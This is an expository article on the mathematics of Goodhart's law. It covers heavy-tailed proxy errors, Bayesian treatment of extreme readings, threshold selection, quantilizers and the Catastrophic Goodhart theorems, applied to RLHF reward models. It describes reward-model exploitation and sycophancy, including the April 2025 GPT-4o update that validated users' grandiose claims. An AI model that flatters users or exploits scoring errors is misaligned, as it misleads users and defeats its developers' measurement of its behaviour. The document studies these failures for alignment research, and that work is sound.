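# Heavy-tailed proxy errors and when optimizing a proxy yields no true gain

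## Proxies, errors and the tails of distributions

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people optimize because they cannot measure what they want. Universities count citations when they want good science, and AI developers use an automatic judge to score a chatbot's answers when they want answers that serve the user. A proxy usually tracks the goal fairly well in ordinary cases, but it may not among the cases with the highest scores. Goodhart's law, a maxim that grew out of a 1975 remark by the economist Charles Goodhart, states that "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Recent mathematical work examines a narrower question, whether choosing higher scores always brings more true value when a score equals true value plus an error. The answer depends heavily on how often the error is very large.

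Write V for the true value of an option, U for its proxy score and X for the error, the gap between them. Then

U = V + X.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) uses citations as its everyday example. V is how good a scientist someone is, which nobody knows how to express as a formula, and U is the scientist's citation count on a suitable scale. X is everything else that affects the count, such as working in a fashionable field or publishing a widely used dataset. A committee that hires only from the very top of the citation list may be selecting for V, X, or some mixture of the two.

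With a language model, V is how much an answer helps the person who asked, and U is the score the answer receives in training. Flattery can raise the score above the answer's true value, and X is the difference. In April 2025, OpenAI shipped an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it validate almost anything users told it, including one user's claim to feel like a god and a prophet. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. Lambert points out in *Lecture 9* of a course on this kind of training that the training run had looked healthy on OpenAI's metrics.

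The equation U = V + X assumes nothing, because X is defined as U minus V. The assumptions concern how quickly large errors become rare and how X relates to V. Many of the theorems assume that X and V are independent, so that knowing an option's true value gives no information about its error. Real proxies often violate this assumption.

### How fast a tail falls

The tail of a distribution gives the probability of exceeding each high level. The table shows this probability at 5, 10 and 20 units for three standard distributions, whose tails fall at very different rates.

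| Level | Normal (standard deviation 1) | Exponential (mean 1) | Power law (tail 1/x²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 148 | 1 in 25 |
| 10 | 1 in 1.3 × 10²³ | 1 in 22,026 | 1 in 100 |
| 20 | 1 in 3.6 × 10⁸⁸ | 1 in 485 million | 1 in 400 |

The event is four times rarer at 20 than at 10 under the power law, about 22,000 times rarer under the exponential, and more than 10^65 times rarer under the normal.

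The normal column agrees with the figures in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* (Dowd, Cotter and colleagues, 2008), which were worked out after a remark by the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs. He said in August 2007 that the bank had seen moves of 25 standard deviations several days in a row. Under a normal distribution, one such day should occur once in 10¹³⁵ years. The shape of the tail matters more than Dowd and colleagues allowed. They dismissed the defence that real losses have fatter tails, arguing that even a probability of about 10⁻³⁶ would make no practical difference. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) compares the normal with a Student t distribution, a bell-shaped curve with power-law tails, whose tail exponent is 2. The Student t distribution's chance of exceeding 10 units is 1 in 203, and the same formula gives roughly 1 in 1,250 at 25 units, which on daily data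 is about once every five years.

For selection, the important quantity is how much harder it is to find an error one unit larger. Suppose an error already exceeds 10. The chance that it also exceeds 11 is about 1 in 40,000 under the normal distribution, 37% under the exponential and 83% under the power law. The exponential's 37% is the same at every level. As the level rises, the chance falls towards zero under the normal and rises towards 100% under the power law, so under the power law, the larger an error already is, the easier it is to find one a unit larger.

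### Heavy and light tails

The exponential's constant price makes it a natural yardstick. In the definition given by Nair, Wierman and Zwart, in *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, a random variable X is heavy-tailed if, for every μ > 0,

lim sup exp(μx) · P(X > x) = ∞ as x → ∞,

and light-tailed otherwise. In words, a heavy tail falls more slowly than every exponential, however gently that exponential declines. The power law passes the test, because exp(μx)/x² grows without limit for any positive μ. The lognormal passes too, even though its mean, variance and all higher moments are finite. The exponential with mean 1 fails. Its product is exp((μ − 1)x), which grows when μ exceeds 1 but stays bounded when μ is 1 or less, and the definition demands growth for every μ. So the exponential sits on the border, just on the light side. The normal lies well inside.

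Equivalently, X is heavy-tailed exactly when the average of exp(sX) is infinite for every s > 0, a condition that will matter for trained models. The definition covers only the right tail, which matters most here because optimization favors overrated options over underrated ones.

Nair and colleagues warn that different research communities use "heavy-tailed", "fat-tailed", "long-tailed" and "power-law" interchangeably, or give one word several meanings. They also argue that heavy tails should not be surprising, and list city sizes, earthquakes, stock returns and book sales among the many quantities that have them. How common they are is a reason to take heavy-tailed errors seriously, but it doesn't establish whether a particular proxy's errors are heavy-tailed.

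A language model with a limited context length can produce only finitely many texts, so their scores are bounded and cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) therefore call a distribution effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches sufficiently large values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over the range it covers.

### Reward models, policies and KL divergence

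Much of the work on this question concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and train a reward model on these preferences. Finally, they adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers higher. RLHF is now one stage in a longer process that also includes training on tasks whose answers a program can check.

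A reward model is a network, usually a language model with a small extra output layer, that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number r. Its training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected by a human or AI judge. The model gives the preferred answer a probability of

1 / (1 + exp(−(r_preferred − r_rejected)))

of winning, and training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores enter this formula. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and the error X has a definite value only up to a constant. The formula also sets no ceiling on r.

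A policy is a model's probability distribution over outputs. The reference policy, written π₀, is the model before optimization, most often the instruction-tuned model from the first step. KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far a new policy π has moved from it:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / π₀(y) ),

where the sum runs over all outputs y. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Take an answer that the reference policy gives once in a thousand times. A policy that gives it one time in ten, and otherwise keeps the old proportions, has moved 0.37 nats. If the answer had been a one-in-a-million rarity, the same change would cost 1.06 nats. The answer is a thousand times rarer and the cost has not even tripled, because rarity enters only through a logarithm.

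Developers commonly train the policy to maximize the average of U minus β · KL(π‖π₀), where β sets the strength of the penalty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason for the penalty, which is that a policy that maximizes the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. Staying near the reference policy should keep the answers within the range where the reward model is reliable. When an optimal policy exists, it is given by exponential tilting, which multiplies each output's reference probability by exp(U/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. The rescaling constant depends on the average of exp(U/β) under the reference policy, and a heavy tail in U makes that average infinite. What a KL penalty can guarantee therefore depends on how heavy the tail of U is.

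Best-of-n samples n answers from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, with no further training. When scores are bounded and some regularity conditions hold, this comes close to the optimal policy under a KL limit, according to results cited in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) treats both methods as ways of reweighting the reference policy towards answers with higher scores. So even if flattering answers score worse than honest ones on average, they may still become more common under strong optimization if the very highest scores go to flattery. Theorists often study a cruder version of this reweighting, in which the optimizer keeps every option whose score exceeds a threshold.

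### Four ways for true value to go

Optimization grows stronger as the threshold rises, n grows or β shrinks. The natural baseline is the average of V before optimization. Relative to that baseline, there are four possible outcomes.

As the proxy score rises, true value may keep rising too, or approach its maximum if it has one. It keeps rising when the true value V and the error X are independent and both normal. If their variances are equal, each further unit of score adds half a unit of true value on average, however high the score already is.

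True value may instead level off above its starting average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang take a V spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that its starting average is 0.5, and add an independent exponential error. If the error has a mean of 0.2, their formula puts the average V of the selected options at 0.81 for every threshold above 1. With a mean error of 1, the average levels off at only 0.58. This happens because the probability that an exponential error exceeds a given size falls by the same factor with each additional unit. Raising the threshold further therefore removes good and bad options in the same proportion, so the average V of those that remain doesn't change.

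A third possibility is that true value returns to its starting average. When El-Mhamdi and Hoang replaced the exponential error with a power law, average V first climbed and then dropped sharply back towards 0.5. The error's standard deviation was only 1/256 of the true value's, so the proxy was very accurate by ordinary standards. That accuracy did not help because, with a power-law error, a very high threshold barely favors the best option (V = 1) over the worst (V = 0). With exponential errors of mean 0.2, the best option is 148 times as likely as the worst to clear any threshold above 1. With a 1/x² tail and a threshold of 100, it is only 2% more likely.

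Last, optimization may do harm by leaving true value below its starting average. This cannot happen with thresholds, best-of-n or exponential tilting if the error is independent of true value V, because all three favour higher scores and, for a given error, an option with more true value scores higher. It can happen if the error depends on V. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which average V falls without limit, even though the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of V.

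These results describe where V ends up under strong optimization, but V can behave quite differently along the way. In the power-law example, someone who stops early keeps a real gain. The fall in V after its peak is overoptimization, and it can happen whether V finally settles at its starting average or below it.

Other authors classify these outcomes differently, and their labels conflict. El-Mhamdi and Hoang look at the correlation between proxy and goal among the top scorers. They call Goodhart's law weak when this correlation is near zero and strong when it is negative, so their "strong" includes the power-law example, where V only returns to 0.5. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, use "strong" only when the true value falls to its minimum. Their "weak" covers any true value that stays below its maximum, including both the plateau and the return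 to the starting average. When the correlation fades but V still reaches its maximum, as with two normal distributions, they call the effect "benign".

"Catastrophic Goodhart" refers to this return to the starting average. Thomas Kwa and Drake Thomas introduced the term in a 2023 essay, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, for cases where selecting on a high score, which they call conditioning, leaves a result "as bad as if we hadn't conditioned at all". The catastrophe is losing all the benefit that optimization was supposed to bring. The term doesn't imply a disaster in the world, or even an outcome worse than the reference policy's. In the 2024 paper, Kwa and colleagues use it for policies whose proxy reward is arbitrarily high while their true value is no better than the base model's. That paper often sets the starting average to zero, so a statement there that V goes to zero means that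 the policy's true value returns to its starting level while its proxy score is far higher.

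## One extreme measurement and how far to believe it

Statisticians studied the simplest version of this problem long before reward models existed. Someone takes one noisy reading U of an unknown quantity V, gets a value far higher than expected, and has to estimate V. In Bayesian statistics, they combine the prior, which is the distribution of V before the reading, with the distribution of the error X. This gives the posterior, which is the distribution of V given the reading, and the estimate is the posterior's mean.

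In 1973 the statistician Philip Dawid published conditions on the two distributions under which a sufficiently extreme reading has no effect on the posterior. Anthony O'Hagan followed in 1979 with conditions that are easier to check. *Bayesian Heavy-tailed Models and Conflict Resolution* (O'Hagan and Pericchi, 2012) reviews some fifty years of such work. In the review's terms, two sources of information, such as a prior and a reading, conflict when they point to quite different values. When both distributions are normal, the posterior lies between those values, even if both sources make that middle region implausible. When only one distribution has a heavy tail, the posterior can be based on the other source alone.

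Statisticians usually want to disregard extreme measurements in this way. *A New Bayesian Approach to Robustness Against Outliers in Linear Regression* (2016) concerns fitting a line to data, where a few outliers can distort the result if the model assumes normal errors. It uses this theory to limit their influence. The same mathematics is a problem for someone optimizing a proxy, because they were searching for an extreme score. If the right response to that score is to disregard it, the search has gained them nothing.

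### Readings of 10 and 100

Suppose V has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reading is either 10 or 100. The estimate of V depends on the instrument's error distribution. The Laplace distribution in the table is two exponential tails back to back. The Cauchy distribution is bell-shaped, with a density proportional to 1/(1 + x²) and tails so heavy that it has no mean.

| Error distribution | Estimate of V at a reading of 10 | Estimate of V at a reading of 100 |
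|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 5 | 50 |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cauchy, scale 1 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

All six numbers come from Bayes' rule. If the reading is u and the true value is v, the error must be u − v, so the posterior density at v is proportional to

exp(−v²/2) · p(u − v),

where p is the density of the error.

With normal noise, the exponent of this product is −v²/2 − (u − v)²/2, which equals −(v − u/2)² plus a term that doesn't involve v. The posterior is therefore a normal distribution centred on u/2. An equal split of u between v and the noise is the most likely explanation because the log-likelihood falls with the square of each deviation. A single deviation of 10 lowers it by 50 nats, while two deviations of 5 lower it by 25 in total.

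With Laplace noise, p(u − v) is proportional to exp(−(u − v)) for every v below the reading. As a function of v, this is proportional to exp(v), and multiplying it by the prior gives exp(−v²/2 + v), a normal distribution with mean 1 that doesn't depend on the reading. Values of v above the reading follow a different formula, but the prior makes them so improbable that they have a negligible effect. If the reading rises from 10 to 100, the estimate of v stays near 1 and all 90 additional units are attributed to error.

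Cauchy noise contributes the factor 1/(1 + (u − v)²). At a reading of 10, this factor is 1.23 times as large for v = 1 as for v = 0. At a reading of 100, it is only 1.02 times as large, so the reading barely changes the prior. The numerically averaged estimate of the true value is 0.204 at a reading of 10 and 0.020 at a reading of 100. The estimate rises to a peak of about 0.75 at a reading near 2.5 and then declines, so a reading of 2.5 is better evidence of a high true value than a reading of 100.

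### The slope of the error's log-density

A theorem by Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, explains the pattern for true values that have a maximum and a minimum. It relies on the slope of the error's negative log-density,

ψ(x) = −d/dx ln p(x),

which is the cost, in nats, of making an error of size x one unit larger. Crediting v units of the reading to true value shrinks the error from u to u − v. That makes the error more probable by the factor

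p(u − v) / p(u) = exp( ∫ ψ(t) dt ), with t running from u − v to u.

If the slope is close to some constant λ over this stretch, the factor is close to exp(λv). The posterior is then the prior with each value v reweighted by exp(λv). This is exponential tilting again, with λ in the place of 1/β and the true value in the place of the proxy score. The average after tilting is

m(λ) = E[V · exp(λV)] / E[exp(λV)],

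where E denotes an average over the prior. At λ = 0 it equals the prior average of V, and as λ grows it climbs towards the maximum of V.

Gui and colleagues assume that V is bounded and independent of X, that the error's density is positive and reasonably smooth, and that the slope ψ(x) approaches a limit λ*, possibly infinite, as x grows. They prove that the estimate of V then approaches m(λ*) as the reading grows. For normal errors, the slope grows without bound and the estimate approaches the highest value V can take. For Laplace errors, the slope settles at 1 divided by the scale, and the estimate levels off between the prior average and that maximum. For power laws and the lognormal, the slope approaches zero and the estimate returns to the prior average. When the slope has a limit, the error is heavy-tailed, as defined earlier, if and only if that limit is zero.

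A true value V that is 0 or 1 with equal probability illustrates the theorem. At a reading of 10 with scale-1 noise, the odds in favour of V = 1 are about 13,000 to 1 under normal errors, 2.7 to 1 under Laplace errors and 1.23 to 1 under Cauchy errors. At a reading of 100, the normal odds rise to about 10^43 to 1, the Laplace odds stay at 2.7 to 1 and the Cauchy odds fall to 1.02 to 1. The formula for m(λ) also explains the plateaus of 0.81 and 0.58 that El-Mhamdi and Hoang obtained with exponential errors, which are m(5) and m(1) for a V uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

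The theorem does not cover the earlier example, because a V with a standard normal prior has no maximum, but the tilt still explains the numbers. Tilting a standard normal by exp(λv) moves its mean from 0 to λ, so the estimate is roughly equal to the slope. The Laplace slope is 1 at every positive error. The Cauchy slope is 2x/(1 + x²), or 0.198 at an error of 10 and 0.020 at 100. The normal slope is x itself, which changes too much over the relevant range to be treated as constant. As v increases, the remaining error u − v shrinks, and the slope shrinks with it. The estimate is the point where the prior's slope, v, equals the error's slope, u − v, which is half the reading.

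For errors whose tail falls like 1/x^ν, Gui and colleagues also derive how quickly the estimate returns. Its excess over the prior average is approximately

(ν + 1) · Var(V) / u.

The Cauchy has ν = 1, which gives 2/u and matches the 0.2 and 0.02 in the table. With ν = 3 the excess would be about 0.4 at a reading of 10, so under a somewhat lighter power law it still falls back toward zero, but later. The formula doesn't contain the scale of the error, which is why El-Mhamdi and Hoang's proxy failed under a power law despite its great accuracy. Making the Cauchy noise a hundred times smaller would extend the range of believable readings, but the estimate at a reading of 10 would still be about 0.2.

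Gui and colleagues show that if the slope ψ never decreases, a higher reading never lowers the estimate, whatever the prior on a bounded V. If ψ does decrease somewhere, there is some two-valued V for which the estimate falls over part of the range as the reading rises. For Cauchy errors, ψ rises to 1 at an error of 1 and then declines.

The slope far out can also differ from the slope among ordinary errors. Suppose that 999 readings in 1,000 have standard normal noise and the remaining one has Cauchy noise. With the standard normal prior, the estimate at a reading of 4 is about 2, as it would be if all the noise were normal. At a reading of 10 it is 0.2, because a reading that high almost certainly comes from the rare Cauchy noise. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that, for bounded V, any share of heavy-tailed error, however small, eventually returns the estimate to the prior average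 as the reading grows. Checking an instrument on a few hundred ordinary cases would probably not reveal the problem.

### When the extreme reading is credible

A high reading can be credible when the heavy tails are in the quantity being measured rather than in the noise. *Bayesian surprise* (2017), a short post, compares a normal quantity measured with Cauchy noise with a Cauchy quantity measured with normal noise. In the second case V and X swap roles, so at a reading of 10 the expected error is 0.20 and the estimate of V is 9.80. At a reading of 100 the estimate is 99.98. The more extreme the measurement, the more completely the reader of the instrument believes it and disregards the prior. *Asymptotic results for Normal-Cauchy model* (Cook, 2010) analyses this second case for the average of several readings. The theorem of Gui and colleagues excludes it because it assumes that V is bounded.

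If both distributions are Cauchy with scale 1, the expected value of V is half the reading by symmetry, as it is when both are normal. But V is likely to be close to that value only in the normal case. At a reading of 100, V is almost certainly within about two units of 50 if both distributions are normal. If both are Cauchy, V has only about a 4% chance of lying between 10 and 90, because either V or the error almost certainly accounts for nearly all of the reading.

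How far to believe an extreme measurement therefore depends on how heavy the error's tail is compared with the true value's. These results are cleanest for one unknown quantity. O'Hagan and Pericchi list proofs that extend to several locations and scales, but they warn that the theory is far from covering models as complex as those in routine use. Part of the difficulty is that the posterior's normalizing constant is an integral that also changes as the outlier moves away, as *Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models* (2025) explains.

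### Trial results that are too good to be true

Eric Neyman's *How much do you believe your results?* (2023) illustrates the same phenomenon informally, using an imagined government programme that runs randomized trials of 2,000 health interventions. True quality has a standard normal distribution, and each trial adds normal noise of standard deviation 1. Although the trials are unbiased, the programme's director should expect an intervention that scores 4 to have a quality of only 2, which Neyman describes as believing the results "fifty percent".

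In a second programme, half of the trials have noise of standard deviation 3. The variance of their results is 1 + 9 = 10, and true quality accounts for only 1 of that 10, so the director should discount each of their scores to 10% of its value. A score of 10, about the highest in the programme, implies an expected quality of 1. The noisy trials produce all the top scores, but after discounting, the ten most promising interventions almost certainly all come from the precise trials. The top intervention after discounting probably comes from a precise trial even if the interventions in the noisy trials are better by a standard deviation on average.

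Neyman then supposes that the director can't tell which trials were noisy. A high score is now evidence about the trial as well as the intervention. The chance that the trial was precise is about 50% at a score of 2 and 8% at a score of 4, so the expected quality drops from 0.60 to 0.53 between those scores. It then rises to 1 at a score of 10, because even the worst trials have normal noise, whose slope keeps growing.

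The recovery disappears if there is no cap on how noisy a trial might be. When Neyman gives the unknown noise level a lognormal distribution, expected quality peaks at 0.57 for a score of about 2.8 and falls at higher scores. That peak is the 72nd percentile of true quality, so no score can raise the director's estimate of an intervention into the top quarter. In the terms used above, averaging normal noise over a lognormal noise level produces a heavy-tailed error whose slope approaches zero.

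Commenters on Neyman's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum disputed whether real trials look like this. One argued that the best interventions are so much better than average that ordinary experimental noise hardly affects estimates of their quality. The commenter also said the noise should be normal because, by the central limit theorem, averages of many independent measurements are close to normal. Neyman answered that the noise would be normal if its size were known, and that the lognormal described uncertainty about that size. This answer seems right for studies that an outsider reads in a journal. The central limit theorem covers the sampling error of a well-run trial but not errors from a flawed design, and Neyman thinks most of the noise in real studies comes from design choices and circumstances.

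The critic's other point, about the spread of true quality, is harder to dismiss. Another reader of the essay said that a Cauchy distribution fits more than 20,000 effects in the Cochrane database of medical trials very well when each effect is divided by its standard error. If so, one should discount small results heavily and very large ones hardly at all, the opposite of Neyman's advice. But dividing by the standard error relies on the noise estimate reported for each trial, which is what Neyman doubts. Neyman left open what happens when true quality and noise both have fatter tails than in the essay.

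Thomas and Kwa describe *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* as "something of a sequel" to Neyman's essay, although they wrote it independently. They consider an optimizer that keeps every option scoring above a threshold, whereas Neyman considers a director who interprets one score at a time.

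## Keeping every option above a score threshold

An optimizer that keeps every option scoring at least t ends up with an average true value of

E[V | X + V ≥ t],

which averages the single-reading estimates over all scores from t upwards. Thomas and Kwa worked out what happens to it as t grows, assuming that V and X are independent but allowing V to have no maximum. Their proofs appeared in *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* (2023), a technical appendix to their essay. Kwa and colleagues restated the results a year later as Theorems 5 and 6 of their paper, whose other theorems deal with KL penalties.

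### What the two theorems require

Write F̄_X(t) for the probability that the error exceeds t, and F̄_V(t) for the probability that the true value does. Theorem 5 gives conditions under which strong selection gains nothing. Besides independence, it requires that

- V has a finite mean;
- X is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed;
- for some p > 1, the ratio t^p · F̄_V(t) / F̄_X(t) goes to zero as t grows.

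Then E[V | X + V ≥ t] approaches E[V], the average true value before any selection, as t grows. The last condition requires the ratio of the error's tail probability to the true value's to grow faster than linearly. It holds for any V that has a maximum, and for a normal V with a power-law or lognormal error.

By Theorem 6, E[V | X + V ≥ t] grows without limit as t increases if two conditions hold. First, F̄_X(t + 1) / F̄_X(t) must go to zero, which means that an error above t becomes ever less likely to exceed t + 1. Normal errors meet this condition, and any fixed step could replace the step of one unit. Second, V must have a finite mean and no upper bound, but its tail can be light or heavy.

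Neither Theorem 5 nor Theorem 6 covers exponential errors, because their tail is too light for the first and the ratio in the second stays constant. The mean of a standard normal V therefore levels off as the threshold rises, just as it does for single readings.

### One big jump

A distribution on the positive numbers is subexponential if two independent samples from it satisfy

P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X₁ > x) → 2 as x → ∞.

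The 2 appears because, for large x, the chance that at least one of the two samples exceeds x by itself is almost exactly 2 · P(X₁ > x). The definition therefore means that the sum is hardly ever large unless one of the samples is. Probabilists call this the principle of a single big jump. *Essays on regular variations in classical and free setup* (2011) illustrates it with insurance, where ruin usually builds up from many small shocks but in catastrophe models comes from one large shock.

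Suppose the probability that a sample exceeds x is 1/x² for x ≥ 1. The sum of two independent samples then exceeds 100 about 2.09 times as often as a single sample does, and in 96% of those cases at least one of the two exceeds 100 by itself. For two independent exponential samples with mean 1, the sum exceeds 100 101 times as often as a single sample does, and at least one exceeds 100 by itself in only 2% of those cases.

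In *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables*, Lehtomaa (2015) worked out how two samples share a given large sum when their density is proportional to exp(−x^α). If α is above 1, each sample contributes about half. If α is below 1, one sample contributes nearly everything. At α = 1, the exponential case, every split is equally likely.

When the sum of more than two heavy-tailed samples is very large, the largest sample accounts for the excess. *Conditional Distribution of Heavy Tailed Random Variables on Large Deviations* (2009) proves that the remaining samples are then distributed almost as they would be without the condition on the sum. Theorem 5 is similar, in that the error pushes the score over the threshold and V keeps its original distribution.

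The lognormal, every power law and tails like exp(−√x) are all subexponential. (In another branch of statistics, "sub-exponential" means nearly the opposite, a tail that falls at least as fast as some exponential.) Some heavy-tailed distributions are not subexponential, but they take some effort to construct. An exercise in *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* gives an example in which V is standard normal and the error takes the values 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, with probability 2/3ⁿ for the value 2ⁿ. The error's tail is roughly a power law, but it falls in steps. When the threshold equals a large power of two, about half of the selected options have an error of exactly that size and passed only because V was positive, so the average V of all selected options is 0.40. When the threshold is midway between two large powers of two, the average is practically zero. The average keeps moving between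 these values as the threshold rises, so it has no limit.

A big jump in the error doesn't by itself eliminate the gain, either. Lehtomaa found that the density proportional to exp(−x − √x) is light-tailed, yet when two samples from it have a large sum, one usually contributes nearly all of it. If an error has this density and V has a maximum, the error again supplies nearly all of a high score. But the slope of the error's negative log-density approaches 1 instead of zero, so the average of V levels off above its starting value, as it does with exponential errors.

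### One good option in a hundred

Suppose 1% of options are good, with V = 10, and the rest are worthless, with V = 0. The error X satisfies P(X > x) = 1/x² for x ≥ 1, so it is never below 1. An option passes the threshold t if its error exceeds t − 10 when it is good, or t when it is worthless. The table covers a pool of one million options, 10,000 of them good. The last column uses an exponential error of scale 1 instead of the power law.

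| Threshold | Good options passing | Worthless options passing | Share good | Average score | Share good, exponential error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10,000 | 39,600 | 20% | 10.4 | 60% |
| 11 | 10,000 | 8,182 | 55% | 16.5 | 99.6% |
| 20 | 100 | 2,475 | 3.9% | 39.6 | 99.6% |
| 100 | 1.2 | 99 | 1.2% | 199.9 | 99.6% |

Under the power law, selection works well up to a threshold of 11. Every good option still passes, because even the smallest possible error carries it over, so raising the threshold removes only worthless options. Above 11, good options also need a larger error to pass. At a threshold of 20, a good option needs an error above 10 and a worthless one needs an error above 20. The first is only four times as common as the second, and worthless options outnumber good ones 99 to 1, so most options that pass are worthless. At a threshold of 100, the factor of four falls to 1.23.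 As the threshold rises further, the share of good options among those that pass falls back toward its original 1%.

As the threshold rises from 11 to 100, the average true value of the selected options falls from 5.5 to 0.12. Their average score rises from 16.5 to 199.9, so someone who watched only the scores would see steady progress. The best threshold depends on how V is distributed, which the person using a proxy usually doesn't know.

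With the exponential error, a good option is 22,026 times as likely as a worthless one to pass any threshold above 10, so the share of good options among those that pass stays at 99.6%. This depends as much on the error's small scale as on its light tail. With an exponential error of scale 10, the factor would be only 2.7 and the share would level off at 2.7%, far below the 55% reached with the power-law error at its best threshold. The weight of the tail determines where V ends up as the threshold rises without limit, but at moderate thresholds the typical size of the errors can matter more.

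### Where the gain goes

The proof of Theorem 5 compares how often options of different true values pass. Let f_V be the density of V, and let

Q(v) = F̄_X(t − v) / F̄_X(t),

which is how many times likelier an option of true value v is to pass than one of true value zero. The average V after selection is then

∫ v · f_V(v) · Q(v) dv / ∫ f_V(v) · Q(v) dv.

If Q equaled 1 everywhere, this ratio would be the starting average. The proof splits the range of v into four regions to show that the numerator approaches E[V] and the denominator approaches 1. The cuts are at −h(t), h(t) and t − h(t), where h grows to infinity, but so slowly that lowering the threshold from t to t − h(t) hardly changes the probability that the error exceeds it. For a 1/x² tail, h(t) = √t works, so at a threshold of 10,000 the cuts are at −100, 100 and 9,900.

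Options with V below −h(t) are less likely to pass than average ones, so selection reduces their weight. Even before selection, their contribution to the average of V goes to zero as h(t) grows, because V has a finite mean.

Q is close to 1 between −h(t) and h(t) (0.98 to 1.02 in the example), so selection barely changes the distribution of V there. As t grows, this region widens until it holds practically all of V's original distribution, which is why the limit is E[V].

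Between h(t) and t − h(t), an option can pass only if V and X are both fairly large. The one-big-jump principle makes this combination rare. Two samples of the error would seldom exceed t in this way, and V, with its lighter tail, does so even more seldom. But the average counts each option in proportion to v, which in effect makes the tail of V heavier by a linear factor. The condition with p > 1 ensures that even this weighted tail stays lighter than the error's. (Kwa and colleagues replace v by t at this step. That cruder bound works only if h can grow fast enough, as it can for power laws, while weighting by v avoids the difficulty.)

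Options with V above t − h(t) need little or no error to pass the threshold. Their contribution is at most the v-weighted tail of V beyond t − h(t), divided by F̄_X(t), and this bound goes to zero under the same condition. Such options exist whenever V has no maximum, but as t rises, they are increasingly outnumbered by ordinary options that pass because of huge errors.

The proof of Theorem 6 is much shorter. Choose any level c, say 50, and compare options with V below c to options with V above c + 1. Every option in the lower group needs an error above t − c to pass, while an error above t − c − 1 is enough for anything in the upper group. The odds of the lower group against the upper one among selected options are therefore at most

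[F̄_X(t − c) / F̄_X(t − c − 1)] · [P(V < c) / P(V > c + 1)].

The first factor goes to zero by assumption, and the second is a fixed number, however large. So for a high enough threshold, nearly all selected options have a true value of at least c. A few very bad options can't drag the average down, because selection within the lower group also favours higher values of V, so that group's average is at least what it was before selection. Since c was arbitrary, the average true value of the selected options grows without bound as the threshold rises.

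The argument gives no useful bound on how quickly options above c + 1 come to dominate. If one option in a billion is above c + 1, the first factor has to fall below one in a billion before those options dominate.

### When both tails are heavy

As with single readings, a heavy-tailed error is harmless if the true value has a sufficiently heavier tail. Theorem 5 then applies with V and X swapped, so as the threshold rises, the average error among selected options returns to its average among all options.

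If the true value V and the error X have the same subexponential distribution, as with two Cauchy distributions, nearly all of a high score comes from one or the other with equal probability. If one has a slight advantage, the effect depends strongly on the shape of the tails. Suppose V has the same kind of distribution as X, but on half the scale. With 1/x² tails, V still accounts for about one high score in five at any high threshold t, and the average V keeps growing in proportion to t. With tails like exp(−√x), V accounts for about one score in 10¹⁸ at a threshold of 10,000. Both pairs are heavy-tailed, but only the second meets the conditions of Theorem 5.

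The linear factor matters because the theorem is about averages. Suppose the error has the tail 1/x² and the true value has the slightly lighter tail 1/x^2.5, both starting at 1. At a threshold of 10,000, only about 1% of the selected options pass because of their true value. But the average true value of that 1% is nearly 17,000, which raises the average over all selected options to about 165, compared with 1.7 before selection. As the threshold rises, this average grows without limit, while the share of options that pass because of their true value falls to zero. Someone who picks thousands of the selected options would therefore benefit greatly, but someone who picks just one will almost certainly get nothing better than a random draw.

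### Never worse than random, given independence

The appendix also proves that if error and true value V are independent, selection by threshold never lowers the average true value. Suppose an option's error is x. The option passes exactly when V is at least t − x, so passing options with this error have an average true value of E[V | V ≥ t − x]. This is at least E[V], because discarding the lowest values of V can't lower the average. Since this holds for every x, it also holds for the average over all selected options.

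The argument assumes independence when it treats options with error x as having the same distribution of V as all the others. If large errors occur mainly on bad options, this step fails, and selection can do harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi later formalized Goodhart's law without assuming independence. *On Sums of Conditionally Independent Subexponential Random Variables* (2008) gives conditions on the strength of the dependence under which the big-jump principle still holds, but those results describe how large sums arise and do not guarantee that selection leaves V unharmed.

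### Keeping a fixed top fraction

A designer can also fix the fraction of options to keep and let that fraction determine the threshold. In 2015 Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed this as a safer way to use an imperfect objective. Her "quantilizer" starts from a base distribution, such as the actions a person might plausibly take, ranks the actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presents it as a formal version of satisficing, or settling for a good enough option instead of the best. Kwa and colleagues similarly describe threshold selection as a model of an agent that takes random acceptable actions.

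Quantilizing is the same as keeping every option above a score threshold, apart from ties. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) sets the threshold at the lowest score that no more than a fraction q of the base distribution exceeds. The quantilizer multiplies the probability of every action above the threshold by 1/q, drops every action below it, and gives the leftover probability to the action at the threshold. With continuous scores, this means keeping the options with U ≥ t, where t is chosen so that a fraction q of options score at least t. Theorems 5 and 6 then cover what happens as q goes to zero.

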